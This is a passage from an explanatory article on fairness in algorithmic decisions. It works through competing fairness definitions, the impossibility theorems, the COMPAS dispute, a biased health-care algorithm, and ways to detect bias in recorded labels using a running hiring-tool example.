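A conditional version compares selection rates only among people who share some legitimate characteristic, such as a licence the job requires. Grazioso and colleagues liken the choice of characteristic to objective justification in EU law. They also warn that if the characteristic is itself a proxy, the comparison can hide a disparity.

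Equal error rates requires two equations to hold, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Equalized odds addresses the complaint of a qualified applicant who had a worse chance than equally qualified people in another group. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed it in 2016, along with a weaker definition, equality of opportunity, which compares only true positive rates.

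Predictive parity requires equal precision:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

This matters mainly to the decision-maker. If 80% of the people a tool selects from group A are qualified but only 60% of those it selects from group B are, recruiters have a reason to distrust its recommendations for B, and that distrust may harm qualified people from B.

Calibration applies the same idea to every score s, instead of only to the final decision:

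P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version of calibration in which the score must also equal the share of people with that score who are qualified, so 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 must be qualified. They argue that if the same score means different things for different groups, anyone using the scores has an incentive to take group membership into account. Educational and psychological testing has long treated calibration as a standard check for bias.

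A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a tool gives only two scores above its cutoff, 0.6 and 0.9, and each matches the actual outcome rate in both groups, A and B. If half of the people it selects from A score 0.9, but only a quarter of those it selects from B do, precision is 75% for A and 67.5% for B.

Any of these four tests can also miss unfairness to a combination of groups. If Black men, Black women, white men and white women are equally common, and a tool selects every Black man and every white woman but nobody else, its selection rates are equal by race and by sex, yet it selects no Black women. Grazioso and colleagues report that Michael Kearns and others call this fairness gerrymandering and want parity to hold for every such subgroup. But many subgroups are too small for anyone to estimate their rates reliably.

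### Definitions that compare individuals

Averages are little comfort to someone who has lost out to a near-identical rival. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

dist(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) stands for the chances the system gives person x, such as a 70% chance of an interview, and dist measures how far apart two people's chances are. The other side, d(x, y), is a number from 0 to 1 for how much x and y differ in ways that matter for the job. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points. An ordinary cutoff usually breaks this rule, because it guarantees an interview to an applicant just above it and gives no chance to an almost identical applicant just below it. A system that obeys the rule has to make some decisions partly at random.

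The hard part is choosing the distance measure d. Dwork and colleagues imagine a public measure, open to revision, that a regulator might impose or a civil rights organisation might propose. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) builds one for a small sample of job applicants. For features such as experience, it divides the difference between two people by the largest difference in the data. But if women have less experience on average because they take more career breaks, this measure counts them as less similar to the men who get hired. Grazioso and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that "treat like cases alike" remains empty until someone decides which differences matter.

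Counterfactual fairness addresses the complaint "you would have chosen me if I had belonged to the other group". Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it as follows, for a person from group A with known features x:

P(D[G←A] = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D[G←B] = 1 | X = x, G = A)

D[G←B] is the decision the same person would have received if they had belonged to group B. To calculate it, a developer needs a causal model, which is a set of equations describing what causes what. The developer uses the person's record to estimate their unobserved background traits, changes the group, and recalculates everything the group influences, ending with the decision. This goes further than swapping the name on a CV, because the person's school or postcode might also have been different.

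Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else, so a price based on car colour alone overcharges them. In a simple linear model, the insurer can make the price fair by including race in the calculation, because the formula can then discount the part of the preference unrelated to aggression.

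The weakness of counterfactual fairness is that it relies on a causal model, which Kusner and colleagues call a strong assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that one must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge which are close to the real one. For example, it is not obvious what a particular woman's CV would contain if she had been a man all her life.

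Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, doubt that counterfactual fairness is separate from demographic parity. The simplest way to achieve counterfactual fairness is to base decisions only on traits that group membership did not cause. If nothing else links those traits to the group, they are equally common in both groups, so the groups are selected at the same rate, as demographic parity requires.

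The definitions also differ in how much a tester has to know. The table applies them to the hiring tool from the first section, which selected 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B.

| Definition | What a tester needs | Result for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Groups and decisions | Fails: selection rates of 50% and 30% |
| Equal error rates | Groups, decisions and labels | Fails: true positive rates are both 80%, but false positive rates are 20% and 8.6% |
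| Predictive parity | Groups, decisions and labels | Passes: precision is 80% for both |
| Calibration | Groups, scores and labels | Unknown without the scores |
| Individual fairness | An agreed measure of similarity | Unknown |
| Counterfactual fairness | An agreed causal model | Unknown |

### Why the hiring tool cannot pass every test

More engineering cannot close the hiring tool's gap in false positive rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why, using an identity that follows from counting people.

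Take a group of N people, of whom a share p are qualified. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of qualified people that the tool misses, so it correctly selects Np × (1 − FNR) people. It also wrongly selects N(1 − p) × FPR people, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision, which statisticians also call positive predictive value or PPV, is the correct share of all selections. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong selections for every correct one, which means that

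N(1 − p) × FPR = Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by N(1 − p) gives the identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For the hiring tool, PPV is 0.8 and 1 − FNR is 0.8 in both groups, so only p can make their false positive rates differ. Group A's false positive rate is (0.5/0.5) × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and group B's is (0.3/0.7) × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6%. In both groups, the tool selects one unqualified person for every four qualified people it selects. But group B has fewer qualified people, so it gets fewer of these mistaken selections, and they are spread over more unqualified people.

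If the employer equalizes error rates by raising B's false positive rate to 20%, the tool selects 140 unqualified people from B instead of 60, and precision for B falls from 80% to 63%. Selection rates still differ. McNamara proves that when error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Here that is 20 × 0.6 = 12 percentage points. The tool selects 50% of A and 38% of B, an impact ratio of 0.76, which is still below four-fifths. A more accurate tool would have a worse impact ratio, because the gap in selection rates grows towards 20 points as errors disappear.

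Now suppose that the employer leaves group A's selection rate unchanged and raises B's just enough to reach an impact ratio of 0.8. The tool must then select 400 people from B, but B has only 300 qualified people. Precision for B is therefore at most 75%, which the tool reaches only if it selects all 300. If it still selects 240 of them, precision is 60%.

The employer could also raise the impact ratio to 0.8 by selecting fewer people from A, but this would not help anyone in B. If it selected 375 people from A instead of 500 and precision stayed at 80%, it would interview 300 of A's 500 qualified applicants. Qualified people from A would then have a 60% chance of selection, compared with 80% for those from B.

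A group's selection rate equals its base rate multiplied by its true positive rate and divided by its precision. If two groups have the same true positive rate and precision, their impact ratio is therefore the ratio of their base rates, which for this employer is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. For this pool of applicants, no tool could satisfy a law that required equal true positive rates, equal precision and an impact ratio of 0.8.

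### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues showed a similar result for systems that give people scores between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions: strict calibration, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. The last two correspond to equal error rates. They proved that a system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

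The proof is short. With strict calibration, the scores of ten people who each have a score of 0.6 add up to 6, which is also the expected number of qualified people among them. The same holds at every score, so all the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. Let x be the average score of an unqualified person and y the average score of a qualified one. By the other two conditions, x and y are the same for both groups. For the employer's two pools of applicants, this gives:

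Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 700x + 300y = 300

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Putting that into the second gives 400x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every unqualified person must score 0 and every qualified person must score 1, which is perfect prediction. If the groups had equal base rates, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three conditions but is useless for choosing whom to interview.

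The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of human recruiters as much as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come arbitrarily close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a Northpointe program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years, and concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. The table uses ProPublica's data and counts a score above 4 as high risk. The counts come from *The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017), and the error rates follow from those counts and a regression by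 Chouldechova.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,695 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Labelled high risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Labelled high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black ones to get a low-risk label. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races, as the last row shows. Anthony Flores and colleagues also criticised ProPublica's analysis and added that the scores were well calibrated.

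Both sides had correct numbers. Because base rates differed and precision was roughly equal, the error rates could not all match. Chouldechova also calculated that closing the gap in false positives while keeping precision equal at 59% would require the program to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend, instead of 28%.

The arithmetic shows that such a gap can arise without prejudice or carelessness on Northpointe's part, but not that equal precision was the right standard. If a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who were never going to reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants like them. More serious criminal records do not fully explain the gap. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a high-risk label among defendants who did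 not reoffend were still 1.7 times higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, down from 2.6 times.

Miconi points out that the program gave high-risk labels to more Black defendants than reoffended (2,174 against 1,901) but to fewer white defendants than reoffended (854 against 966), a difference that got less attention. Unequal base rates and equal precision do not by themselves force this difference, since the hiring tool has both and selects exactly as many people from each group as are qualified. Miconi attributes the difference to low-risk labels also being about equally reliable for both races. The theorems explain why some gap was unavoidable, but a critic can still ask why Northpointe's program had this particular one.

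### Keeping calibration and equalizing one kind of error

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated system that cannot equalize both kinds of error can often equalize the more harmful one, but only by making its predictions worse for the group it serves better. The system replaces its estimates for a random share of that group with the group's base rate. If the hiring tool served group B better, an applicant from B with an excellent CV might randomly get a score of 0.3, the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because 30% of the people who receive that score this way are qualified.

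Most people would find this hard to accept in a court or a hospital. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method makes fewer errors if developers cannot improve the original predictions and insist on calibration, though another method might spread the burden more evenly within the group.

Experiments by Pleiss and colleagues were also discouraging. On the Adult census records, equalizing false negative rates between men and women widened the gap in false positive rates. On the COMPAS data, the method could not equalize false positive rates, because that would have required predictions for white defendants that were worse than giving them all the same score. The method added little error only on a set of heart patients, where the researchers equalized a weighted sum of the two error rates and the two age groups were already close. Pleiss and colleagues advise practitioners to choose either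 calibration or equal error rates. For COMPAS, they argue that the most useful change would be to improve predictions for Black defendants with more data or more relevant features.

### Decisions with more than two outcomes

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes. A lender may offer several interest rates, and an employer may reject an applicant, arrange a phone call or go straight to an interview. Grazioso and colleagues extended the group definitions to such cases. Demographic parity then requires each outcome to be equally common across groups. The definition based on equal error rates requires each kind of mistake to be equally common across groups, and it treats confusing "interview" with "phone call" as a different kind of mistake from confusing "interview" with "reject".

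The central conflict remains when a system predicts three or more outcomes. If base rates differ, no imperfect system that meets some mild conditions can have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions. But the conflict between equal error rates and equal selection rates can sometimes be avoided. When base rates differ, a useful system that predicts two outcomes cannot have both, but one that predicts three or more can if the groups differ only in ways that the system cannot detect. Suppose that a lender's model predicts whether people will repay early, repay on time or default. Both definitions can hold if the groups have the same share of defaulters and differ only in how many people repay early, and the model cannot distinguish early payers from punctual ones. Grazioso and colleagues expect this to be exceedingly rare in practice.

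Their more practical finding is that a common shortcut, turning several outcomes into a yes-or-no question before testing, can misstate disparities. They divided the people in the Adult dataset into three classes by income and education and trained a model to predict the class. The rates at which the model predicted each class for men and women differed by up to 32 percentage points. When they trained a model to separate only the class with low income and low education from everyone else, the gap was 2 points. Across their experiments, the shortcut understated disparities by as much as 40 points, though it sometimes overstated them.

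Part of this understatement comes from the measure of disparity, which is the worst gap for any class. The 32 points came from people with low income and high education, and a tester who checked each class in turn would have found them. The danger is greatest when an organisation can choose a single yes-or-no question for its audit.

### Is near enough good enough?

People who run real systems don't expect rates to match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and precision to each differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. They found many combinations of rates that satisfy all three limits when base rates differ by 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20. This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which does not specify how quickly the conflict grows as the base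 rates move apart.

Bell and colleagues then looked for such solutions in five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other subjects. Of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a protected characteristic, only 3 had no solution. Solutions were easier to find when base rates were near 50%. In American data on travel times, base rates differed by 21 points between racial groups, but a solution existed as long as the system selected between 5% and 55% of people. In Ukrainian results for a German exam, where few pupils had the outcome being predicted, base rates differed by 18 points between rural and urban pupils, and no solution existed.

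Bell and colleagues searched for a set of people to select using an optimization program that was given everyone's true outcome. A developer has to work from features and does not know who will turn out to be qualified. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable model is a separate problem. Their three conditions also did not include equal selection rates, so the results do not show whether an employer can satisfy the four-fifths rule as well.

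The hiring tool, with its 20-point gap in base rates, fails the 5-point test. If group A's results stay the same, B's false positive rate can rise to only about 12% before its precision or true positive rate differs from A's by more than 5 points. That is still about 8 points below A's false positive rate of 20%. But the employer could pass by interviewing fewer people. If it selected 300 from A, of whom 240 were qualified, and 200 from B, of whom 150 were qualified, precision would be 80% for A and 75% for B, true positive rates 48% and 50%, and false positive rates 12% and 7.1%. The groups would then be within 5 points of each other on all three measures.

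This matches a finding by Bell and colleagues that tight limits on how many people a system can select often make fairness easier to achieve. In this example, though, part of the improvement comes from how they measure it, because any two small percentages are within 5 points of each other. An unqualified applicant from A would still be 1.7 times as likely to get an interview as one from B, and the impact ratio would be only 0.67. How much "approximately fair" means depends on whether a requirement limits the difference between two rates or their ratio.

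### Choosing the complaint that matters most

Another reply is that few decisions call for every definition at once. Miconi associates equal error rates with the defendant, who wants to know how likely the system is to flag an innocent person, and predictive parity with the judge, who wants to know how far to trust a flag. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and anyone who agrees has a reason to give priority to false positives. If a high score brings help, such as extra tutoring, false negatives matter more, because the people with a grievance are those the system overlooks.

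Demographic parity also suits some decisions better than others. If an illness is more common in one sex, doctors would not want to diagnose it equally often in men and women. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates reasonable for jobs and university places, where they may be legally required, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

This is a good answer to the theorems, as long as someone makes the choice before seeing the results. An organisation that chooses afterwards can usually find a measure that its system passes, even though a critic can usually find another that it fails. Bell and colleagues recommend setting the size of the tolerance in advance too, in consultation with the people concerned and experts in the field.

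Equal true positive rates seem a natural first requirement for a hiring tool, because a qualified person's chances should not depend on her group. An employer whose predictions are accurate enough can also meet this requirement without hiring anyone unqualified. But this reasoning holds only if the records are right about who is qualified.

### What if the labels are wrong?

The impossibility theorems treat the recorded labels as the truth. Kusner and colleagues argue that this assumption causes the conflict between the definitions. If a protected characteristic has caused the difference in outcomes, they say, a fair system should predict only the part of those outcomes that the characteristic did not cause. By construction, that part has the same base rate in every group, so the exception for equal base rates applies and the definitions no longer conflict.

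One of their examples is a city that uses arrest records to decide where to send police. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, so the records partly measure where officers were looking. Correcting for this would make the predictions of crime more accurate. In a harder example, prejudiced employers turn some people down for jobs, and those people then default on loans more often because they are out of work. These defaults really happen, so a lender that ignored the part of the risk due to prejudice would treat its customers more justly but lose money on some of the loans. People who agree on every number can still disagree about whether the lender should bear the cost of other people's discrimination.

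The problem also affects COMPAS. Chouldechova cites national figures showing that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another, the base rates, error rates and precision that both sides relied on could all be misleading.

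## Can a test detect bias that is already in the records it uses?

A test that compares a system's decisions with past records cannot detect bias in those records. Equal error rates, predictive parity and calibration are all calculated as if the recorded labels were correct, so a system that copies biased labels can pass all three.

In the hiring example, the recorded results can be far from the real ones. Suppose 500 people in group B were qualified, but past managers recorded only 300 of them as qualified, while the records for group A are correct. The tool selects 240 of the 300, so its true positive rate for B appears to be 80%, the same as for A. It also selects 60 of the 700 people recorded as unqualified, and these count as errors. But 200 of those 700 were qualified. If the 60 selections are spread evenly among the 700, about 17 of them were qualified people (60 × 200/700). The tool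 has therefore selected about 257 of B's 500 qualified people, so its real true positive rate for B is about 51%.

| Rate for group B | Against the record | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 300/1,000 = 30% | 500/1,000 = 50% |
| Selection rate | 300/1,000 = 30% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| True positive rate | 240/300 = 80% | 257/500 = 51% |
| False positive rate | 60/700 = 8.6% | 43/500 = 8.6% |
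| Precision | 240/300 = 80% | 257/300 = 86% |

The even spread of errors is an assumption. If none of the 60 were qualified, the real true positive rate would be 48%, and if all of them were, it would be 60%. Both figures are far below group A's 80%. A more accurate tool would not solve the problem, because accuracy here means agreement with the managers. A tool that reproduced their record perfectly would have a measured true positive rate of 100% but a real one of 60%.

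Developers usually test a model on cases set aside from the same records it was trained on, so the test cases contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training cases. Ceccon and colleagues could measure the damage from mislabelling only because they deliberately added errors to the training data and left the test data unchanged. An employer with only one set of records has no test data free of those mistakes, so it can't measure the damage this way.

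### A health tool that passed a test on cost

The American health care algorithm described earlier had this problem, and researchers found it because they had a second set of measurements. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the full study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, in their university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

A large hospital ran a programme that gave patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. It used an algorithm that predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, without data on race. The hospital automatically flagged patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with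 their costs, diagnoses and laboratory results.

The algorithm looked fair when tested against its own label, cost, because its scores were about equally well calibrated for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The result was different when the outcome was health. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

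The earlier estimate that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5% comes from a simulation of this automatically identified group. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally ill.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

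| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding patients who scored highly on the other two labels, so comparing accuracy would have given little warning that the choice of label almost doubled the share of Black patients.

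Doctors corrected very little of the bias. They saw the scores together with information from patients' records, and 19.2% of the people who entered the programme were Black. That share would have been 18.3% with patients picked at random from those with the same scores, and 26.9% with those in the worst predicted health picked at each score.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without any special fairness technique.

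A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of health too. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, and if these are more common among Black patients, even the new label understates their needs. The laboratory results are a useful check because they do not depend on a doctor's opinion, but they exist only for patients who had the tests.

### Measures that accept the record and measures that do not

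Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, sort fairness measures by whether a system that predicts every label perfectly would always pass. They call a measure bias-preserving if such a system always passes, because it would pass even when the labels are biased, and bias-transforming otherwise. Of 20 measures in a 2018 review, 13 are bias-preserving, including equal error rates, predictive parity and calibration. Demographic parity, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness are bias-transforming.

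The theorems on conflicting fairness definitions make an exception for perfect prediction, so they do not prevent a system that reproduces the record exactly from passing all the bias-preserving measures at once. Wachter and colleagues conclude that choosing between those measures settles how a system should distribute its errors relative to the record, but not whether the record was an acceptable target.

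They illustrate the danger with school exams. When the pandemic stopped exams in England in 2020, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades so that each school's results resembled its past ones. This held down the marks of strong pupils at schools with weak results, which taught a larger proportion of poorer and ethnic minority pupils. The algorithm reproduced the historical pattern, as its designers intended. After a public outcry, the authorities raised marks to match teachers' predictions. This stopped schools' past results from holding down pupils' marks, but it did not remove the inequality that had contributed to some schools' weak results.

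Equal error rates is a conditional version of demographic parity in which the label itself may justify a difference between groups. An employer that adopts it is in effect treating past managers' opinions as a legitimate reason to select fewer people from group B. Wachter and colleagues also argue that EU law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination, so the employer should have to justify relying on those opinions. That requirement seems right for a label such as "hired", and less of a burden for a label such as "holds the required licence". But the argument is based on an interpretation of the law's purpose, and the equality directives do not prescribe either kind of measure.

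Someone still has to decide how far to trust the record. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities an organisation really cares about, such as ability, from what it can observe, such as test scores. They describe two assumptions that could link them. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives both a compact form. Let Y′ be the true outcome, Y the recorded one and G the group:

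What you see is what you get: Y′ = Y

We're all equal: P(Y′ = 1 | G = A) = P(Y′ = 1 | G = B)

For the hiring tool, the assumption that "what you see is what you get" implies that group B has 300 qualified people. If the record for A is right, "we're all equal" implies that B has 500. The tool's decisions and the managers' records are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which assumption is correct. The true number may also be between 300 and 500, because managers can exaggerate a real difference.

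"We're all equal" can be a factual claim or a moral one. The factual claim is that the groups have the same abilities, which evidence could disprove. The moral claim is that an organisation should treat the groups as equal because any difference between them comes from causes outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Performance data could not refute the moral claim. A regulator that requires demographic parity should therefore explain which claim it is making.

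### Does demographic parity ignore real differences?

Demographic parity ignores the label, so it shows the gap between the tool's selection rates of 50% and 30% whether or not the managers were prejudiced. This is also why critics object, as mentioned earlier, that even a perfectly accurate system can fail the test.

In Ferrara's example, a model's scores differ by gender only because gender is correlated with education, which is relevant to the job. Equalizing the results would make the model less useful. Equalizing results can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Wachter and colleagues, who generally favour bias-transforming measures, warn that a lender that blindly enforced demographic parity might lend to people who could not repay, and that more people in disadvantaged groups might go bankrupt as a result.

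Friedler and colleagues show that if the groups are alike, as assumed, giving them equal decisions guarantees that the process does not discriminate. If the assumption is false, equal decisions discriminate against members of the better-performing group, who lose out to less able people.

For the hiring tool, wrongly distrusting the record and wrongly trusting it both lead to poor selections. If the employer selects 500 people from each group, but the record is right that B has only 300 qualified people, at least 200 of those selected from B will be unqualified. If the employer instead trusts the record and selects 300 people from B, but B has 500 qualified people, at least 200 of them will miss out.

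Supporters of demographic parity can reply that it does not have to be a target. Some tests that European courts use to detect indirect discrimination resemble demographic parity, but courts do not expect selection rates to match exactly, and the organisation can still justify a gap. Under this approach, unequal rates are a reason to examine the record. The employer can defend itself with evidence that the difference in qualifications is real, but not merely by showing that the tool's results match the managers' judgments.

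This reply is convincing for a test that leads to an investigation, but it does not justify a rule that requires equal selection rates regardless of what the investigation finds, unless the people who set the rule are prepared to defend "we're all equal" as a moral claim.

### People whose outcomes nobody observed

Accurate records can still mislead when they are incomplete. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases him, and a lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate and fair the models are for everyone who applies.

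Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications from one group and approves 6,000, and 4,800 of those borrowers repay. The lender knows its precision is 80%, but its true positive rate depends on how many of the 4,000 rejected applicants would have repaid. The rate could be anywhere from 55% (4,800/8,800), if all of them would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. Two groups could therefore have the same precision and very different true positive rates, and the lender could not tell from its records.

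A common shortcut is to calculate error rates only for the people who were accepted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this the naive approach and considers using a second model to predict the missing outcomes. But developers have to train that model on accepted people too, so it may be wrong about applicants who differ from those accepted. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it uses only decisions, which every applicant receives.

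Researchers can sometimes draw conclusions without guessing the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider every pattern of outcomes that the rejected people could have had. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates between two groups. An algorithm is on the "frontier" if no other algorithm improves fairness or either group's accuracy without making another of these three measures worse. If the current algorithm is off the frontier under every possible pattern, their method constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

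Such a replacement could help a claimant in the third step of a US disparate impact case, where the claimant must show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The alternative would have to narrow the gap, not just avoid widening it. The method is still theoretical, since the software and the first applications to real data are in development.

Liu and colleagues can estimate the whole frontier if they assume that two people with the same recorded features have the same chance of a good outcome, whether or not the organisation accepted them. This assumption may be reasonable if software made every past decision from the recorded features alone, but it is doubtful if a loan officer met the applicants and noticed things that were not recorded.

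### Can software find the wrong labels?

Several recent methods search a dataset for signs of label bias. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) is about software that outlines objects in images, such as a mole in a photograph of skin. People draw the outlines used for training, and may draw them more loosely for some groups than for others.

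Testers usually give such software a single score for how well its outlines overlap the recorded ones. Parikh and colleagues point out that a single score hides where and how bias appears.

Parikh and colleagues' method looks for biased outlines without needing correct ones for comparison. It trains models on part of the data, applies them to the rest, and flags the places where a model's confident prediction differs from the outline in the data. If the flags are concentrated in one group, that group's outlines may be biased. Parikh and colleagues stress that these are only indirect estimates, because the model's prediction may be wrong instead. In a set of skin images with a single outline for each, they could not tell whether the differences between skin tones came from bad outlines.

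*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) describes another approach, which starts from test cases that the model gets wrong and traces which training examples contributed most to the mistakes. After the researchers deliberately changed some labels on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, the method flagged mislabelled examples in both. It depends on trustworthy test labels, because without them nobody can tell which test cases the model got wrong. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) looks for bias in health data using learning curves, which track how a model's performance changes as it receives more data.

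All of these methods probably detect inconsistent errors better than consistent ones. If managers underrated a few women at random, a model trained on everyone else might predict higher ratings for those women because they resemble people with good ratings. If managers underrated nearly all women, the model would learn to reproduce the low ratings. Historical bias is often consistent, so a dataset that passes one of these checks could still be badly biased.

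### Evidence from outside the record

The most reliable way to find label bias is to measure the outcome again in a way the original decision-makers did not control. An employer's three main options are later performance, independent re-rating and randomised acceptance.

Later performance can show whether past managers held one group to a higher standard. In the example, 86% of the people the tool selects from B are really qualified, compared with 80% of those from A. If the employer hired all of them, those from B should perform better on average. That would suggest the tool had been too strict with B, but it is only a clue, because averages can differ for other reasons. Supervisors' ratings may reflect the same prejudice as hiring decisions, and Wachter and colleagues point out that someone may fail probation because of a hostile workplace. Objective measures of work, such as errors or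 completed tasks, are better where they exist.

Independent re-rating can include people the employer never hired. Assessors could review a random 100 of the 700 people in B recorded as unqualified, without seeing the original verdict. If 200 of the 700 were qualified, the assessors should find about 29, with a margin of error of roughly 9 either way. A similar sample from A should contain almost no qualified people. The assessors should not see names either. Wachter and colleagues cite an American experiment in which science faculty, both men and women, judged an applicant less competent when the same application carried a woman's name.

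A small re-rated sample can also improve an estimate for the whole pool. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) presents a method that combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones to estimate the gap in true positive rates. In its simulations, a simpler method that assumes the scores work equally well for every group underestimated the bias in the scores when that assumption was false.

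Re-rating corrects the judgement someone made about a file, but not the file itself. If a manager gave women fewer important projects, an honest assessor would still see less experience on the women's CVs.

Randomised acceptance deals with selective labels directly. The lender in the earlier example could approve 200 of its 4,000 rejected applicants at random. If 120 of them repaid, about 60% of all rejected applicants, or 2,400 people, would probably have repaid. The lender's true positive rate would then be 4,800/7,200, or 67%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. This is much narrower than the original range of 55% to 100%, but the lender would lose money on 80 bad loans and may leave those borrowers in debt they cannot manage. Wachter and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that banks would do this regularly, even though such trials would often be the only way to check error rates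 in a deployed system.

Checking the people a system turned down is easier for some other decisions. An employer can interview a few rejected applicants without having to hire them, and a welfare office can investigate a random sample of claims instead of only those its system flagged. Courts cannot reasonably release dangerous defendants at random. But where cases are assigned to judges more or less by chance, the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges gives some idea of how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. This comparison cannot show how defendants whom every judge would detain would have behaved.

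For some outcomes, there is no independent evidence about individuals. Surveys of victims can suggest how much crime the police miss, but they do not identify which defendants reoffended without being caught. A tester can then only work out how wrong the record would have to be to change the result. The hiring tool's recorded true positive rates are equal, but if errors again fall evenly and managers overlooked just 23 qualified people among the 700 they rejected from B, the real rate for B is more than 5 points below A's.

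## What can developers change, and what does each correction cost?

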